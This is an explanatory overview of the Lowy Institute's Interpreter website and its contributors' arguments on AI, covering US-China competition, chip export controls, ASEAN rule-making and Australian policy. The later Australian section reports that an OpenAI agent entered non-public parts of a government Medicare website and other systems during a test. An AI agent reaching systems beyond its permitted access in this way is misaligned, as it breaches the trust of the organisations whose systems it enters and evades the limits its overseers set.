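# The Interpreter: the Lowy Institute's daily commentary site and its writing on artificial intelligence

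## What The Interpreter is and who writes for it

The Interpreter is a website that publishes short opinion articles on international affairs daily. The Lowy Institute, an international policy think tank in Sydney, has run it since 2007. The site mainly covers the politics, security and economics of Asia and the Pacific. Artificial intelligence (AI) has become a regular topic, mostly as a matter of foreign policy: how the United States and China compete over the technology, what Australia should do about systems that other countries build, and which rules Asian governments might agree on.

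Most people who write for The Interpreter come from outside the Lowy Institute. The institute counts more than 21,000 articles by more than 2,000 contributors, while *Lowy Institute for International Policy*, an entry in On Think Tanks' database of policy institutes, lists a total staff of 32 in 2025.

### The institute and its money

Sir Frank Lowy, who founded the institute in April 2003, survived the Holocaust and reached Australia in 1952, aged 21. According to the Lowy Institute's biography, he co-founded the shopping-centre company Westfield in 1960 and was its executive chairman for fifty years. He set up the institute to mark half a century in the country. In an account that the Lowy Institute reprints, he says he was inspired by the American custom of wealthy individuals setting up think tanks, and frustrated that the foreign newspapers he saw on his travels seemed to mention Australia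 only for shark attacks, bushfires and tennis players. He wanted Australia to have a bigger voice abroad and Australians to understand the world better.

Michael Fullilove, now the institute's executive director, wrote the feasibility study in 2002. The principles that came out of the study commit the institute to being independent, non-partisan and evidence-driven, and to being "host of the widest range of opinions but the advocate of none". The last principle matters most for The Interpreter, where articles represent only their authors' views, and two articles in the same week can recommend opposite policies.

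Frank Lowy's gift covered all of the Lowy Institute's costs in its early years. The Lowy family still makes "a significant annual donation", according to the institute's statement on funding, which does not give the amount. The Lowy Institute's *Celebrating 20 Years* reports that external grants and corporate support supplied more than half of the institute's funding by its twentieth year. *Lowy Institute for International Policy*, a profile on the international development news site Devex, lists as sources of income subscriptions, ticket sales, private donations, and sponsorships and grants from companies, foundations and government agencies in Australia and abroad. Companies and government bodies can also become paying members, which gives them priority at events and access to the institute's experts.

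The Australian government funds particular Lowy Institute projects through its foreign ministry, including two maps of aid flows (one for the Pacific, one for Southeast Asia), a development centre, work on the geopolitics of the Pacific, and an unofficial strategic dialogue with China. The Interpreter is not on that list, so it presumably runs on the institute's general income.

The Lowy Institute argues that it is independent because it has so many funders that "no single person, government or entity can influence our research". This is a reasonable argument about any one outside donor, but a weaker one about the founding family, which gives every year and also leads the board. The institute lists Frank Lowy as chairman since 2003 and Steven Lowy as deputy chairman. The family's role on the board does not by itself show how the editors choose articles on AI.

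### From blog to daily magazine

The Interpreter began as a blog in 2007, with Sam Roggeveen as its founding editor. *New Media and Australia's National Security Debate* (2015), an article in the journal *Security Challenges*, describes a "small but fertile and occasionally influential group of blogs" on foreign policy and security in Australia. Academics founded two of them in 2006 with backing from the Australian National University: East Asia Forum, on the politics and economics of the Asia-Pacific, and New Mandala, on the politics of Southeast Asia. The Interpreter had a wider brief, covering world politics from an Australian perspective with an emphasis on Asia. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute started The Strategist in 2012, mainly to cover defence and national security.

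These blogs arrived late in the history of blogging, and non-profit institutions supported all of them to some degree. In the American pattern, at least as the story went, lone enthusiasts turned a hobby into a media business. The Interpreter therefore never had to rely on advertising or subscriptions, and it could draw on a think tank's events and contacts from the start. For the site's fifth anniversary, the institute held a discussion between Roggeveen and James Fallows of *The Atlantic* about old and new political media, and the recording is in the Lowy Institute's *Lowy Lecture Series*.

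The institute now calls the site an online magazine. The output is large for so small an organisation. *Celebrating 20 Years* gave a total of more than 18,000 articles, and the figure of more than 21,000 dates from about three years later, so the site published roughly a thousand articles a year, or about four every working day. The institute also reports more than 18.8 million unique page views for the site between 2021 and 2026, compared with 9.6 million views and downloads for its formal publications. The two measures are not quite the same, but the blog seems to be the most widely read thing the institute produces.

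Daniel Flitton, the managing editor, and Clare Caldwell, the head of editorial, now edit the site with Roggeveen. The Lowy Institute's staff list gives Flitton's fields as Australian foreign policy, politics and intelligence services, and the international relations of Asia. Caldwell's job covers policy publishing and content on foreign policy and strategy. Neither entry mentions technology. The institute employs a program director whose fields include digital technology and disinformation, but the editors must rely heavily on contributors for knowledge of AI.

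### How an article gets in

Anyone who works as an analyst or writer can pitch to The Interpreter. It takes drafts of up to 850 words, written for readers who follow world affairs but may know nothing about the subject. The editors want opinion rather than reportage. An article may question a policy, explain a complicated event or argue for a course of action, and the editors think the best ones often do all three. They highly value an original point of view "with a focus on policy solutions or risk projections", and they ask writers to leave out needless jargon, theory, name-checking and foreign-policy clichés.

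Contributors email their articles as Word documents, and new contributors include a short biographical note with their relevant qualifications. They cite sources with hyperlinks in the text, not footnotes or endnotes. The editors cut and rewrite for style, clarity and length. They do not accept articles that have already appeared elsewhere, but other publications may republish an Interpreter article with permission and an acknowledgement.

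The editors choose the headlines and pictures, so a headline's wording is weak evidence of what a contributor believes. On AI, for instance, a headline about a race or a threat can be much blunter than the article below it.

The length limit also shapes the content. In 850 words a writer can support one claim with a few examples, but cannot present a data set or answer objections at length. Ved Shinde's September 2026 article on autonomous weapons, *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, takes about three minutes to read and covers the war in Ukraine, a Pentagon strategy, simulated dogfights, the Gatling gun and an imaginary replay of the Cuban missile crisis. For several of these, the evidence is in a linked book or paper by someone else, so readers have to follow the links to check the claims. The length limit may explain why an article gives little evidence for a firm recommendation.

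The site describes itself as politically independent and non-partisan. It focuses on the Asia-Pacific but also covers events elsewhere that affect the region or hold lessons for it. An Australian angle is welcome but optional. The AI articles reflect this range. *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance*, from September 2026, deals with rule-making in the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), that region's main intergovernmental body. *The AI "enthusiasm" gap is a dangerous misnomer*, from October 2026, discusses public opinion in China and the United States and what it means for American democracy.

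### Contributors' own use of AI

The submission guidelines also cover the use of AI in writing. Contributors may use AI tools to check facts, help with research and refine their prose, but not to generate "the ideas, arguments or substance" of an article. The guidelines don't require writers to declare what help they had, so the site relies largely on them to follow the rule.

In September 2026 the site ran *Claude for Clausewitz?*, an article on the same question from the analyst's perspective. The title refers to Claude, the chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, and Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian general who wrote *On War*. *Claude for Clausewitz?* argues that foreign-policy analysts do not need a chatbot to write for them and would gain more by using one to look for weak points in their arguments before a critic does.

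The article begins by noting that OpenAI had just used an internal model to solve one of the hardest open problems in mathematics. It argues that if AI can do that, people who study politics and security should look again at what it could do for them. So far they have mostly discussed AI-written text and passing it off as one's own, a habit the article calls unfortunately common. It then lists other uses. The CIA apparently has chatbots that play world leaders. Researchers have tried AI in wargames, large simulations of societies and early warning of conflict, and political risk consultancies combine AI assessments with human judgement. An individual analyst can have a model analyse data, check facts, compile a bibliography or summarise documents. More adventurous analysts can ask it for scenarios of how a crisis might unfold.

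These examples show that people are trying such things, but not that the resulting analysis is better. Even by the article's account, the dashboards that hobbyists build with AI to track wars often have "rather murky effects".

The article and the rule agree on the main point, that the thinking should be the author's, but they differ in emphasis. *Claude for Clausewitz?* rates polishing prose, which the guidelines expressly allow, as the least worthwhile use. It rates stress-testing highest, though that comes closer to what the guidelines restrict. If a chatbot finds the best objection to a writer's case and the writer spends two paragraphs answering it, the answer is the writer's own, but the objection is an argument that a machine generated. A scenario that a model invents and an analyst then interprets raises the same difficulty. A sensible editor would probably allow the objection and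 be warier of the scenario, but the wording of the rule does not settle either case.

The rule applies to contributors, and the editors have some freedom that isn't written into it. For example, the picture at the top of *Claude for Clausewitz?*, a grid of pop-art portraits of the general, is AI-generated, according to its caption.

### Who writes about AI

Each article carries its author's name, usually with a line or two about the author's job. The site's list of The Interpreter's fifty technology articles from July to early December 2025 includes pieces on critical minerals, drones, undersea cables, disinformation and chips, as well as AI, which had no label of its own. By September 2026 the site was filing articles under "Artificial intelligence" as a separate topic.

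The institute's own staff write some of this. In July 2025, for example, Roggeveen asked whether China really poses an existential threat to America, in an article the site filed under technology. Researchers at Asian think tanks also contribute. Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano is a research fellow at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore. According to her Lowy Institute author page, she studies how governments in the Asia-Pacific handle AI, quantum technology and other new fields.

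Academics at all stages of their careers write for the site. Shinde was about to begin a doctorate at Cambridge when his article came out, and had previously spent time at the Asia Society Policy Institute and the American Enterprise Institute. Contributors also include practitioners such as Tom Barber, whom the Lowy Institute lists as a program manager at the Asia-Pacific Development, Diplomacy & Defence Dialogue, with a master's degree in international security. Frank A. Rose, a former US assistant secretary of state, is one of several former officials who have contributed. He wrote in September 2025 about the advanced military technology part of AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States.

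Some contributors develop a position on AI over several articles. Ian Gribble wrote about Australian AI policy in October and December 2025. Vikas Kumar's *Australia's AI edge is staying ready, not leading the race*, from October 2026, extends a claim from one of his earlier articles.

The five people whose posts appear above come from foreign policy, security studies and technology governance, and none has a technical job. Five people are too few to characterise everyone who writes on AI for the site, but their expertise is mainly in what states will do with AI. Contributors tend to rely on others for what the systems themselves can do. Shinde, for example, relies on the defence analyst Paul Scharre's books for the claim that AI pilots outfly humans in simulation.

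### Terms that the articles use

Contributors use several terms that they seldom explain. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, nearly all of which come from the United States or China. Compute means the chips and data centres needed to train and run them. Export controls are government limits on selling a technology to foreigners or giving them access to it. In these articles, the technology is usually advanced chips or AI models. A middle power is a state with real influence that is not a superpower, such as Australia, Japan or Indonesia.

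An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task by itself, for example on the internet. *Claude for Clausewitz?* describes agents that work on an analyst's bibliography, while the agents in Shinde's article fly fighter jets.

Sovereign AI capability is the hardest of these terms to define. In its plain sense it means models, compute and skills that a country controls itself. But the Tech Policy Design Institute, an independent technology think tank, complains in *Expanding AI Sovereignty to AI Agency* (2026) that people use "AI sovereignty" for anything from strategic self-reliance to the preservation of a culture, and treat it as something a country either has or lacks. The institute prefers to assess 103 separate capabilities and to speak of a nation's "AI agency", meaning its power to shape the technology (the term is unrelated to AI agents). The Interpreter's *Why "Australian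 AIs only" is harder than it sounds* shows why the plain sense is hard to apply. An Australian defence system might run on local servers and learn from Australian secrets, yet depend on an American model that its maker keeps replacing and that remains subject mainly to US law.

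## Is AI a contest between the United States and China? What contributors argue

Most Interpreter contributors who write about AI accept that the United States and China are competing over it, but they draw different conclusions. Some want Washington to protect its lead, mainly by keeping advanced chips out of China. Some think "race" is the wrong word and pushes governments towards bad decisions. Others, writing mostly about Southeast Asia, argue that the region's governments can set rules for AI no matter who builds the best models.

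### The case for guarding the American lead

*US-China: The AI rivalry that surpasses summitry* came out on 17 November 2026, days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted the talks to advance a US-China dialogue on AI. The article argues that China will keep looking for ways around American restrictions whatever happens at the summit, so "Washington will need to remain vigilant to stay ahead".

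The article bases its argument on computing power, citing the Lowy Institute's *Asia Power Snapshot* on AI. This data paper found that the United States has a clear lead in frontier model capabilities, driven by its dominance in computing power. If that is right, China erodes the lead by obtaining advanced chips, and export controls protect that lead only to the extent that they are enforced.

Smugglers seem to get some chips into China. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to divert servers containing chips from Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips. They alleged that the scheme sent about US$2.5 billion worth of AI technology to China. In October, Malaysian customs officers seized servers containing about US$12 million worth of AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's airport.

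Chinese companies can also rent time on chips located abroad. *US-China* gives the example of INF Tech, a Chinese start-up that rented restricted chips from an Indonesian firm. It also cites press reports that Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer, runs data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia that appear to serve China. Megaspeed denies breaking export rules.

Washington has tried to close these gaps. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the use of restricted chips through the cloud, but the Senate had not voted on it by mid-November. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee passed in March, would require advanced chips to include a mechanism that verifies their location and detects tampering. In May the Commerce Department moved to block sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside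 China.

These cases show that people try to get around the controls, and that renting may be a bigger loophole than smuggling because the controls do not yet clearly cover it. How much compute China gains is unclear from these cases. The Malaysian seizure was worth about half a percent of the alleged Super Micro scheme, so seizures are a poor guide to the total.

Jonathan Ping's *The troubling reality of DeepSeek's AI model* (2025) concerns the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model startled Western investors in January 2025. Ping hardly discusses chips, objecting instead that DeepSeek's mobile apps reportedly transmit device identifiers, keystroke patterns and IP addresses without encryption, and that DeepSeek stores data in China, where the law requires firms to hand information to the government. He also fears that the model could subtly promote Beijing's view of the world. Australia,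 Italy, Taiwan, South Korea and the United States have banned the app from government devices.

The point about data is a good reason to keep the app off an official's phone, but it does not apply to every use of the model. DeepSeek publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so a company can run the model on its own servers and send nothing to China. Doing so does not by itself remove any bias from training, because that bias comes with the weights. The rest of the article is less careful. Ping repeats a prediction that AI will cause 99% unemployment by 2027, which is now weeks away, and misidentifies Representative Josh Gottheimer as a senator.

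### The case against calling it a race

Sam Roggeveen, the site's founding editor, doubts that AI development is a race with a finish line, a winner and a loser. Roggeveen's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, from January 2026, draws on an annual letter by Dan Wang, who wrote a bestselling book comparing China and the United States.

Wang traces Silicon Valley's view of the race to the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in 2014 for a technological lead large enough for complete world domination. A laboratory might gain one if its AI improved itself so fast that rivals could never catch up, or crippled an enemy's military command systems. Wang takes AI seriously but doubts this idea. He thinks Chinese laboratories are close enough behind to follow soon after an American breakthrough, much as other countries followed the United States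 in building the atomic bomb. He would rather ask who will "win the AI future", which also depends on electricity, factories and how well companies and workers use the technology.

Roggeveen extends the nuclear comparison, arguing that the race for the bomb mattered in the Second World War because the war would have turned out differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built one first. It is less clear that coming second, third or fourth made as much difference during the Cold War. Whether AI is a race therefore depends on whether it will be a more important weapon than nuclear arms, and on whether the United States and China are already fighting for survival or only competing for advantage. Roggeveen leaves both questions open here. The summary line on his July 2025 article about China suggests his answer to the second. It describes the article as arguing that Americans worry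 more about losing their top status than they acknowledge the limits of Beijing's power.

David Tan thinks the United States and China are in a race that one of them can win, and that the Cold War is a dangerously comforting guide to it. Tan's *The nuclear fallacy* (2026) first explains why nuclear deterrence held. Each superpower knew that enough of the other's submarines and missile silos would survive a surprise attack to strike back, so neither could gain by attacking first. Tan argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human abilities, would remove that safeguard. The first country to have it could lock its rival out of the rival's own networks before the rival knew the race was over. Each side would therefore have reason to deploy an unfinished and unsafe system to avoid being second. Tan calls this the "suicide region".

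The article condenses a formal model. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) asked why the United States and China are speeding up when standard investment theory predicts that investors wait under extreme uncertainty. Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains this with a game in which two players choose when to deploy and a catastrophe would hurt both.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose that deploying first is worth 100, that coming second is worth nothing, and that any deployment carries an expected loss of 150 to each side from a possible catastrophe. The country that deploys first ends up with 100 − 150 = −50, and the country that comes second gets 0 − 150 = −150. Going first is better by 100 however large the catastrophe is, because both sides suffer it either way. A greater danger therefore makes more deployments harmful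 without weakening the incentive to go first, which is why Tan finds that the region widens as the potential catastrophe gets worse.

If nobody deploys, though, both countries get zero, which beats −50. In this simple version, each would hold back if it could be sure the other would too, so the result depends heavily on whether they can check. It also depends on the risk being the same whoever deploys. If a more careful developer could make a catastrophe much less likely, the risk would no longer cancel out. Tan ends by calling for a "fundamental restructuring of the game itself" but does not describe one. A way to verify that the other side has stopped would be an obvious candidate, and it would make the sort of dialogue Bessent wanted more valuable than *US-China* allows.

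William Topping's *The real AI gap between China and the West* (March 2026) compares official documents to see what each side thinks AI is for. The White House's AI Bill of Rights of 2022 and the European Union's AI Act treat AI as a source of risks to people's rights. China's national AI plan presents AI as a way to strengthen the economy, defence and the nation. Topping argues that the Western approach spreads authority among many cautious regulators, so hospitals and schools do not know what they may use, while China's gives institutions a clear signal to adopt AI.

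His evidence is 25 conversations with Australian, Chinese and American professionals. Clinicians and teachers told him that colleagues use AI tools informally without knowing whether their institutions permit it. This is believable, but 25 conversations cannot show that the official story causes the confusion, because federal systems with several regulators would probably be slower anyway. China also regulates risk, and its binding rules on generative AI took effect in 2023, before the EU's act.

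*The AI "enthusiasm" gap is a dangerous misnomer*, from October 2026, takes a much less favourable view of China's clear message. It starts from a KPMG survey in which 69% of people in China, but only 35% of Americans, believed that AI's benefits outweigh its risks. Commentators have called this an advantage for China. The article objects that the word "gap" implies Americans have something to fill, as if public doubt were a weakness. It also questions how freely Chinese respondents have embraced the technology, given that the state has silenced and arrested people who criticised digital tools.

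The article's best argument is that Chinese models have spread because companies release them with open weights, free for anyone to use, and not because of public support. Giving up debate and regulation at home would not help Americans compete with them. The article does not show that talk of an enthusiasm gap has made Americans debate the subject less, and it was prominent in the midterm campaign at the time. Topping would probably reply that even justified doubt does harm if a nurse cannot find out which tools the hospital allows. Clearer rules would address his complaint without asking the public to be more enthusiastic.

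### The case that smaller states can make their own rules

*The quiet regionalisation of AI governance*, from September 2026, argues that superpower rivalry has stalled global AI rules, while regional blocs such as ASEAN are moving fast enough to set lasting ones. One way to make the rules last would be to write them into trade agreements. These could include the Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), a pact among Pacific countries and Britain that includes four ASEAN members but neither the United States nor China. Another candidate is ASEAN's own digital economy agreement, which its members began negotiating in 2023.

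The attraction is that trade agreements have a way to enforce promises, which most AI declarations lack:

1. Governments turn a principle into a treaty commitment, for example that developers must assess the risks of certain AI systems before selling them.
2. Each government ratifies the treaty and changes its own law where necessary. The law then applies to companies that do business in the country, including foreign ones.
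3. If a government does not keep the commitment, another member can demand consultations and then take the dispute to a panel.
4. If the panel finds a breach and the government still does nothing, the other member can withdraw trade benefits, for instance by raising tariffs.

How well this works depends on how the agreement is worded. Governments often exempt new subjects from dispute settlement or only promise to cooperate on them, and a panel can do little to enforce such a promise. Trade law can also limit regulation. The CPTPP generally stops members from demanding a software product's source code as a condition of sale, which could hinder a government that wants to inspect an AI system.

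Faiza Saleem is less sure that the region will get that far. Saleem's *Which way for ASEAN's AI governance approach?* (2025) describes ASEAN's voluntary guidelines as a sensible start for countries with little in common. Singapore already has a toolkit for testing AI systems, while Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos are at an early stage. Saleem sees three possible futures. ASEAN's principles could mature into common norms, members could separately copy European, American or Chinese rules, or the region could mix its own framework with outside ones. The first would require a regional review of how members apply the principles, a national AI office in each country, and money and technical help for members that are behind. Saleem also wants the rules to fit with international standards, because about 97% of ASEAN's businesses are small or medium-sized and would struggle to trade under several sets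 of rules.

In January 2026, three Southeast Asian governments acted against Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI offers on the social network X, without waiting for ASEAN. Users were making sexualised fake images of real people, including children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia followed within a day, and the Philippines announced a ban on 15 January. Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano's *What the Grok bans in Southeast Asia tell us about AI governance* argues that these countries had gone from late adopters of AI rules to early movers. Trajano rejects religious conservatism as the explanation, since other religious societies did not act. The three already had the laws and technical means because they had blocked pornography and gambling websites before. They also said they would restore access once the companies obeyed local law and built in better safeguards.

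Ngô Di Lân, a researcher at the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam, wants ASEAN to reach an agreement on autonomous weapons before a crisis. Ngô's *Time for an ASEAN agreement on lethal AI* (2025) begins with the recent border clashes between Cambodia and Thailand, which ended when the leaders met. Ngô argues that if both sides had autonomous weapons, a clash could go from detection to firing in seconds, leaving no time for such a meeting. Ngô also fears that ASEAN's armed forces will import these weapons along with the supplier's software and ideas about when to use force.

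He proposes a narrow treaty. It would prohibit systems that select and strike people without further human oversight, require a human veto over any lethal action, and set a moratorium of at least three to five years on the riskiest deployments. Governments would notify each other of tests and share a hotline for incidents. The treaty would take effect once a set number of states had ratified it, so a few reluctant members could not delay it.

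Ngô's model is the treaty that made Southeast Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone, which is a mixed precedent. ASEAN's members signed it in 1995, but over the next 25 years none of the five recognised nuclear powers signed the protocol asking them to respect it. Autonomy is also harder to verify, because a software update can remove a human veto without changing how the drone looks. It is also uncertain how many governments would join. Liu (2025), in *Southeast Asia Can't Afford to Sit Out the "Killer Robots" Debate*, found that Southeast Asian states' positions on such weapons remain unclear.

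### Would a lead be decisive?

Tan's argument depends on the winner's advantage being almost total and permanent, while Wang and Roggeveen's requires only that a rival catch up before the leader can exploit its position. The size of the gap therefore matters, and recent estimates are small. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between the two countries' frontier models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, and adds that the American nuclear monopoly lasted just four years.

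Such comparisons probably understate the American lead, because they cover only models that outsiders can test. OpenAI's recent mathematical results, for example, came from a model it had not released. But a lead of a few months would be decisive only if the leader could use that time to disable its rival or make its lead permanent. Disabling a nuclear power looks especially hard. Governments designed missile submarines to retaliate even after losing contact with headquarters, and Tan does not explain how an attack on networks would stop them.

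There may also be more than one contest. Brookings, the Washington think tank, finds the United States ahead in AI software and China ahead in "physical AI", such as robots. *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*, another Interpreter article, suggests that the winner may be whoever sells good-enough AI much more cheaply. Neither point rules out a sudden breakthrough. The best test would be to watch the gap between the leading laboratories and those months behind them as AI does more of the work of improving AI. Tan's case becomes much stronger if the leaders pull away, and Wang's does if followers keep matching each advance within months.

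### Do export controls preserve the lead?

The article on the enthusiasm gap cites recent policy reports that support the *Asia Power Snapshot* on compute, giving the United States a clear lead in specialised chips. But Chinese companies also rent compute abroad, so a lead in chips does not show how much they can use.

DeepSeek's experience also suggests that the controls hurt. According to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2025), DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training after failed runs on Huawei's, and used Huawei's mainly to run finished models. That account is from August 2025 and may no longer hold.

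The gap between American and Chinese models shrank while the controls tightened, which is a problem for supporters of controls. The Asia Society uses this to argue that denying China compute does not preserve a lead. Jean Dong and Christoph Nedopil reported a similar criticism in The Interpreter in February 2025, that restrictions push Chinese companies to innovate and to get more out of weaker hardware. But the trend doesn't prove this, because nobody knows how close China would be without the controls, and it might have caught up entirely. The controls have also been inconsistent. According to UTS, Washington let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in August 2025 in return for 15% of the revenue.

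The controls seem to have limited China's compute much more than the quality of its best models. If the Remote Access Security Act became law and Chinese laboratories that rent chips abroad then fell behind those that do not, this would be good evidence that compute still limits them. If their models kept pace, the case for further controls would be much weaker.

### Do regional rules bind foreign companies?

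ASEAN's AI guides are not binding. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026) explains that ASEAN works by consensus and non-interference, so most of its documents do not bind members unless they agree to a treaty. Its example of a treaty is the 2002 agreement on smoke haze from forest fires. That agreement also shows the limits of treaties, since Indonesia, where many of the fires burn, did not ratify it until 2014.

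Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026 and is the region's first binding legal framework on AI, according to the Tech for Good Institute's *The Balancing Act*. The Grok bans show that governments can act against a foreign company within days, though the Daily Guardian's *Grok bans expose deep AI governance gaps in SE Asia* points out that users got around the blocks in seconds with virtual private networks, which hide their location. A ban can still work if the company wants the market enough to change its product.

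Southeast Asian governments also need the companies. Zenobia Chan, in The Straits Times' *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* (2026), argues that what matters in the region is whether AI is locally relevant, continuously available and politically accessible. The cut in foreign access to Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that a government there can lose access for reasons it does not control. A company has less reason to obey a small country acting alone, because it can leave that market without losing much. This is the best argument for acting through ASEAN, whose combined market is much harder to give up. The Philippines, which chairs ASEAN in 2026, has at least raised the possibility. Its technology secretary, Henry Aguda, told Galvez (2026), in *ASEAN may look to Grok episode to align AI oversight*, that the different national responses to the Grok episode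 could help members align their rules.

So far, individual governments have shown that they can bind foreign companies to some extent, but ASEAN has not yet shown this. One test is whether xAI's changes to Grok applied across the region or only where a government had blocked it. A stronger test would be a trade agreement with an AI commitment that members can enforce, followed by a dispute in which a government changed its law and a foreign developer changed its product as a result.

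## What should Australia do about AI built abroad? What contributors argue

Like its neighbours in Southeast Asia, Australia depends on AI that American and Chinese companies build and control. Contributors to The Interpreter wrote about this regularly between December 2025 and September 2026, prompted by a new national plan, a sudden loss of access to two American models, a speech by the prime minister and a break-in by an AI agent.

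### From the National AI Plan to the Medicare intrusion

The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025, and the industry minister, Tim Ayres, launched it with a speech at the Lowy Institute. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *From Algorithm to Biology* explains that the plan ruled out a separate AI law and relied on existing laws. The plan came with A$29.9 million for an AI Safety Institute. The Otago Daily Times' *Australia full speed ahead on AI train* called the plan a major reversal because the government also gave up on mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI.

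On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models released three days earlier. Fable 5 was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected partners for cyber defence. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models running.

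The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic objected that weaker models could do the same things, but it trained a new filter to block the technique. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Anthropic also promised to let US officials test important new models before release.

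Two weeks later Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, announced mandatory Australian Standards for AI. In *AI in Australia's interests*, Albanese (2026) said he would aim to bring the legislation to parliament early in 2027. Large data centres would have to put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out, and artists would control whether AI companies train on their work. Albanese argued that companies need Australia's land and energy, and "that means we can set the terms". He also opened an Office of AI in his own department to design the standards. These plans dealt more with data centres and training material than with how AI systems behave. The AIMN's *Monash experts* (2026) reports that he also proposed AI safety mandates in November.

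By then Australia had had its own incident. On 24 September Albanese disclosed that an OpenAI agent had entered non-public parts of a government website holding aggregate statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent was looking for figures on medicine spending during an internal OpenAI test. Officials found no evidence that it had reached anyone's medical records.

The intrusion happened in June, though some accounts put it in July. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, discussed it with a parliamentary committee as a June incident, and one Interpreter article gives the date as 18 June. The confusion probably comes from a separate incident in July, when OpenAI agents got into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the Medicare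 portal was one of at least four Australian government sites that OpenAI's agents breached.

### Build and control the most important capabilities

*The prime minister has opened the right AI debate* responds to Albanese's July speech. It welcomes his ambition but expresses doubt that data centres alone will achieve it. A foreign company can put a data centre in Australia, keep the model and the expertise at home, and still decide who gets access and at what price. Australia would then supply the land, electricity and water for a technology that others control. The article recommends that the government use investment approvals to secure lasting benefits, such as training, research support and computing time for Australian firms. It argues that Australia should decide what it must control, what it can share and which dependencies it can accept, rather than try to build everything itself.

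The article also discusses what evidence an agency should demand before it trusts an AI system in health, justice or defence. Putting a person in the process is sufficient only if that person understands the system well enough to question it, has the authority to reject its advice and answers for the decision. These requirements would be sensible even for an Australian-built model, and an agency could start on them now.

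Ian Gribble, whom the Lowy Institute describes as an independent adviser in Canberra with more than five decades of experience in defence, government and computing, made a related argument two months before the National AI Plan. In *Australia's AI choice: Standards setter or technology taker?*, he warns that a country which adopts AI built to foreign specifications accepts "an invisible leash". He thinks officials cannot buy a finished system and add Australian values afterwards, so he argues that Australia should write its own guidelines for how developers build AI. Guidelines cost much less than models, but a foreign developer will follow them only if it wants something from Australia, such as customers or a site for a data centre.

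*Why "Australian AIs only" is harder than it sounds* questions whether there is any single thing to control. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had just invited Anthropic to make Australia its "second home". The article compares a deal with the company to the F-35 fighter jet. Australia has the aircraft but needs continual software updates to use it fully, and Australia and Britain set up a laboratory in the United States to produce the jet's mission data. Because Anthropic keeps replacing its models, a deal for one of them could be out of date in six months.

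Secrecy is a further difficulty. Australian officials can restrict a file to Australian eyes only, but if a defence model learns from years of such files and becomes better at identifying submarines, the restriction doesn't cover the new skill. The article therefore argues that Australia should negotiate a continuing part in how these capabilities develop. This is a good argument against relying on one deal for one model, but a weaker one against using a model whose weights Australia holds, because no foreign company can retire that model. The model would fall behind newer ones, but for a job like reading satellite images, an older model that stays available may be more useful than a newer one that might be withdrawn.

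### Choose strengths and stay adaptable

In *Australia doesn't need to win the AI race*, Vikas Kumar argues that Australia should leave frontier models to others. He thinks more of the value in AI is moving to what models run on, such as energy, chips and data centres, and to what companies build with them. Taiwan makes advanced chips, India draws on its software talent and public digital systems, and Singapore has invested in governance and skills. Australia has good universities, critical minerals, renewable energy potential and trusted relationships in the region. Kumar wants the government to connect these assets so that Australia becomes indispensable in selected areas.

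Kumar's second Interpreter article, from October 2026, responds to a White House meeting where the leaders of the main American AI companies made voluntary commitments on internal controls and independent evaluation. He concludes that institutions now change almost as fast as the technology, so a country's strengths have to keep changing too. He uses "capability advantage" to mean coming out of one technological change better placed to undertake the next. A policy should therefore improve the government's technical expertise, make new systems easier to evaluate and leave infrastructure that the next generation of compute can use. Rigid rules designed for one generation of AI may not suit the next.

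The two articles are harder to combine than Kumar suggests. Taiwan became indispensable by committing to chips for decades. But if a country wants to stay adaptable because it cannot know where the next bottleneck will be, it has a reason to avoid commitments of that size. Several modest investments would keep Australia's options open, but they might not make anyone depend on it.

### Bargain with minerals, energy and alliances

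*Power dilution and the AI chokepoint* treats the June access cut as a warning about power between states. AI laboratories must at least obey the law of the country they are in, but nothing comparable restrains that country when it deals with others, so Australia had no recourse when Washington shut off Mythos 5. The article proposes preventing any one state from winning everything. AI needs minerals, chips, data centres and electricity, and a country that supplies one of these can ask for a stake in the industry in return. The article argues that Australia should do this with like-minded countries and push for a global treaty that also shares out AI's profits.

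The article argues for building sovereign AI where possible but favours the Tech Policy Design Institute's idea of "AI agency". On that measure, Australia already does well in critical minerals and specialised datasets, but less well in compute. The article warns that if only one country had artificial general intelligence, every other country's sovereignty would be "conditional", even if that country meant well.

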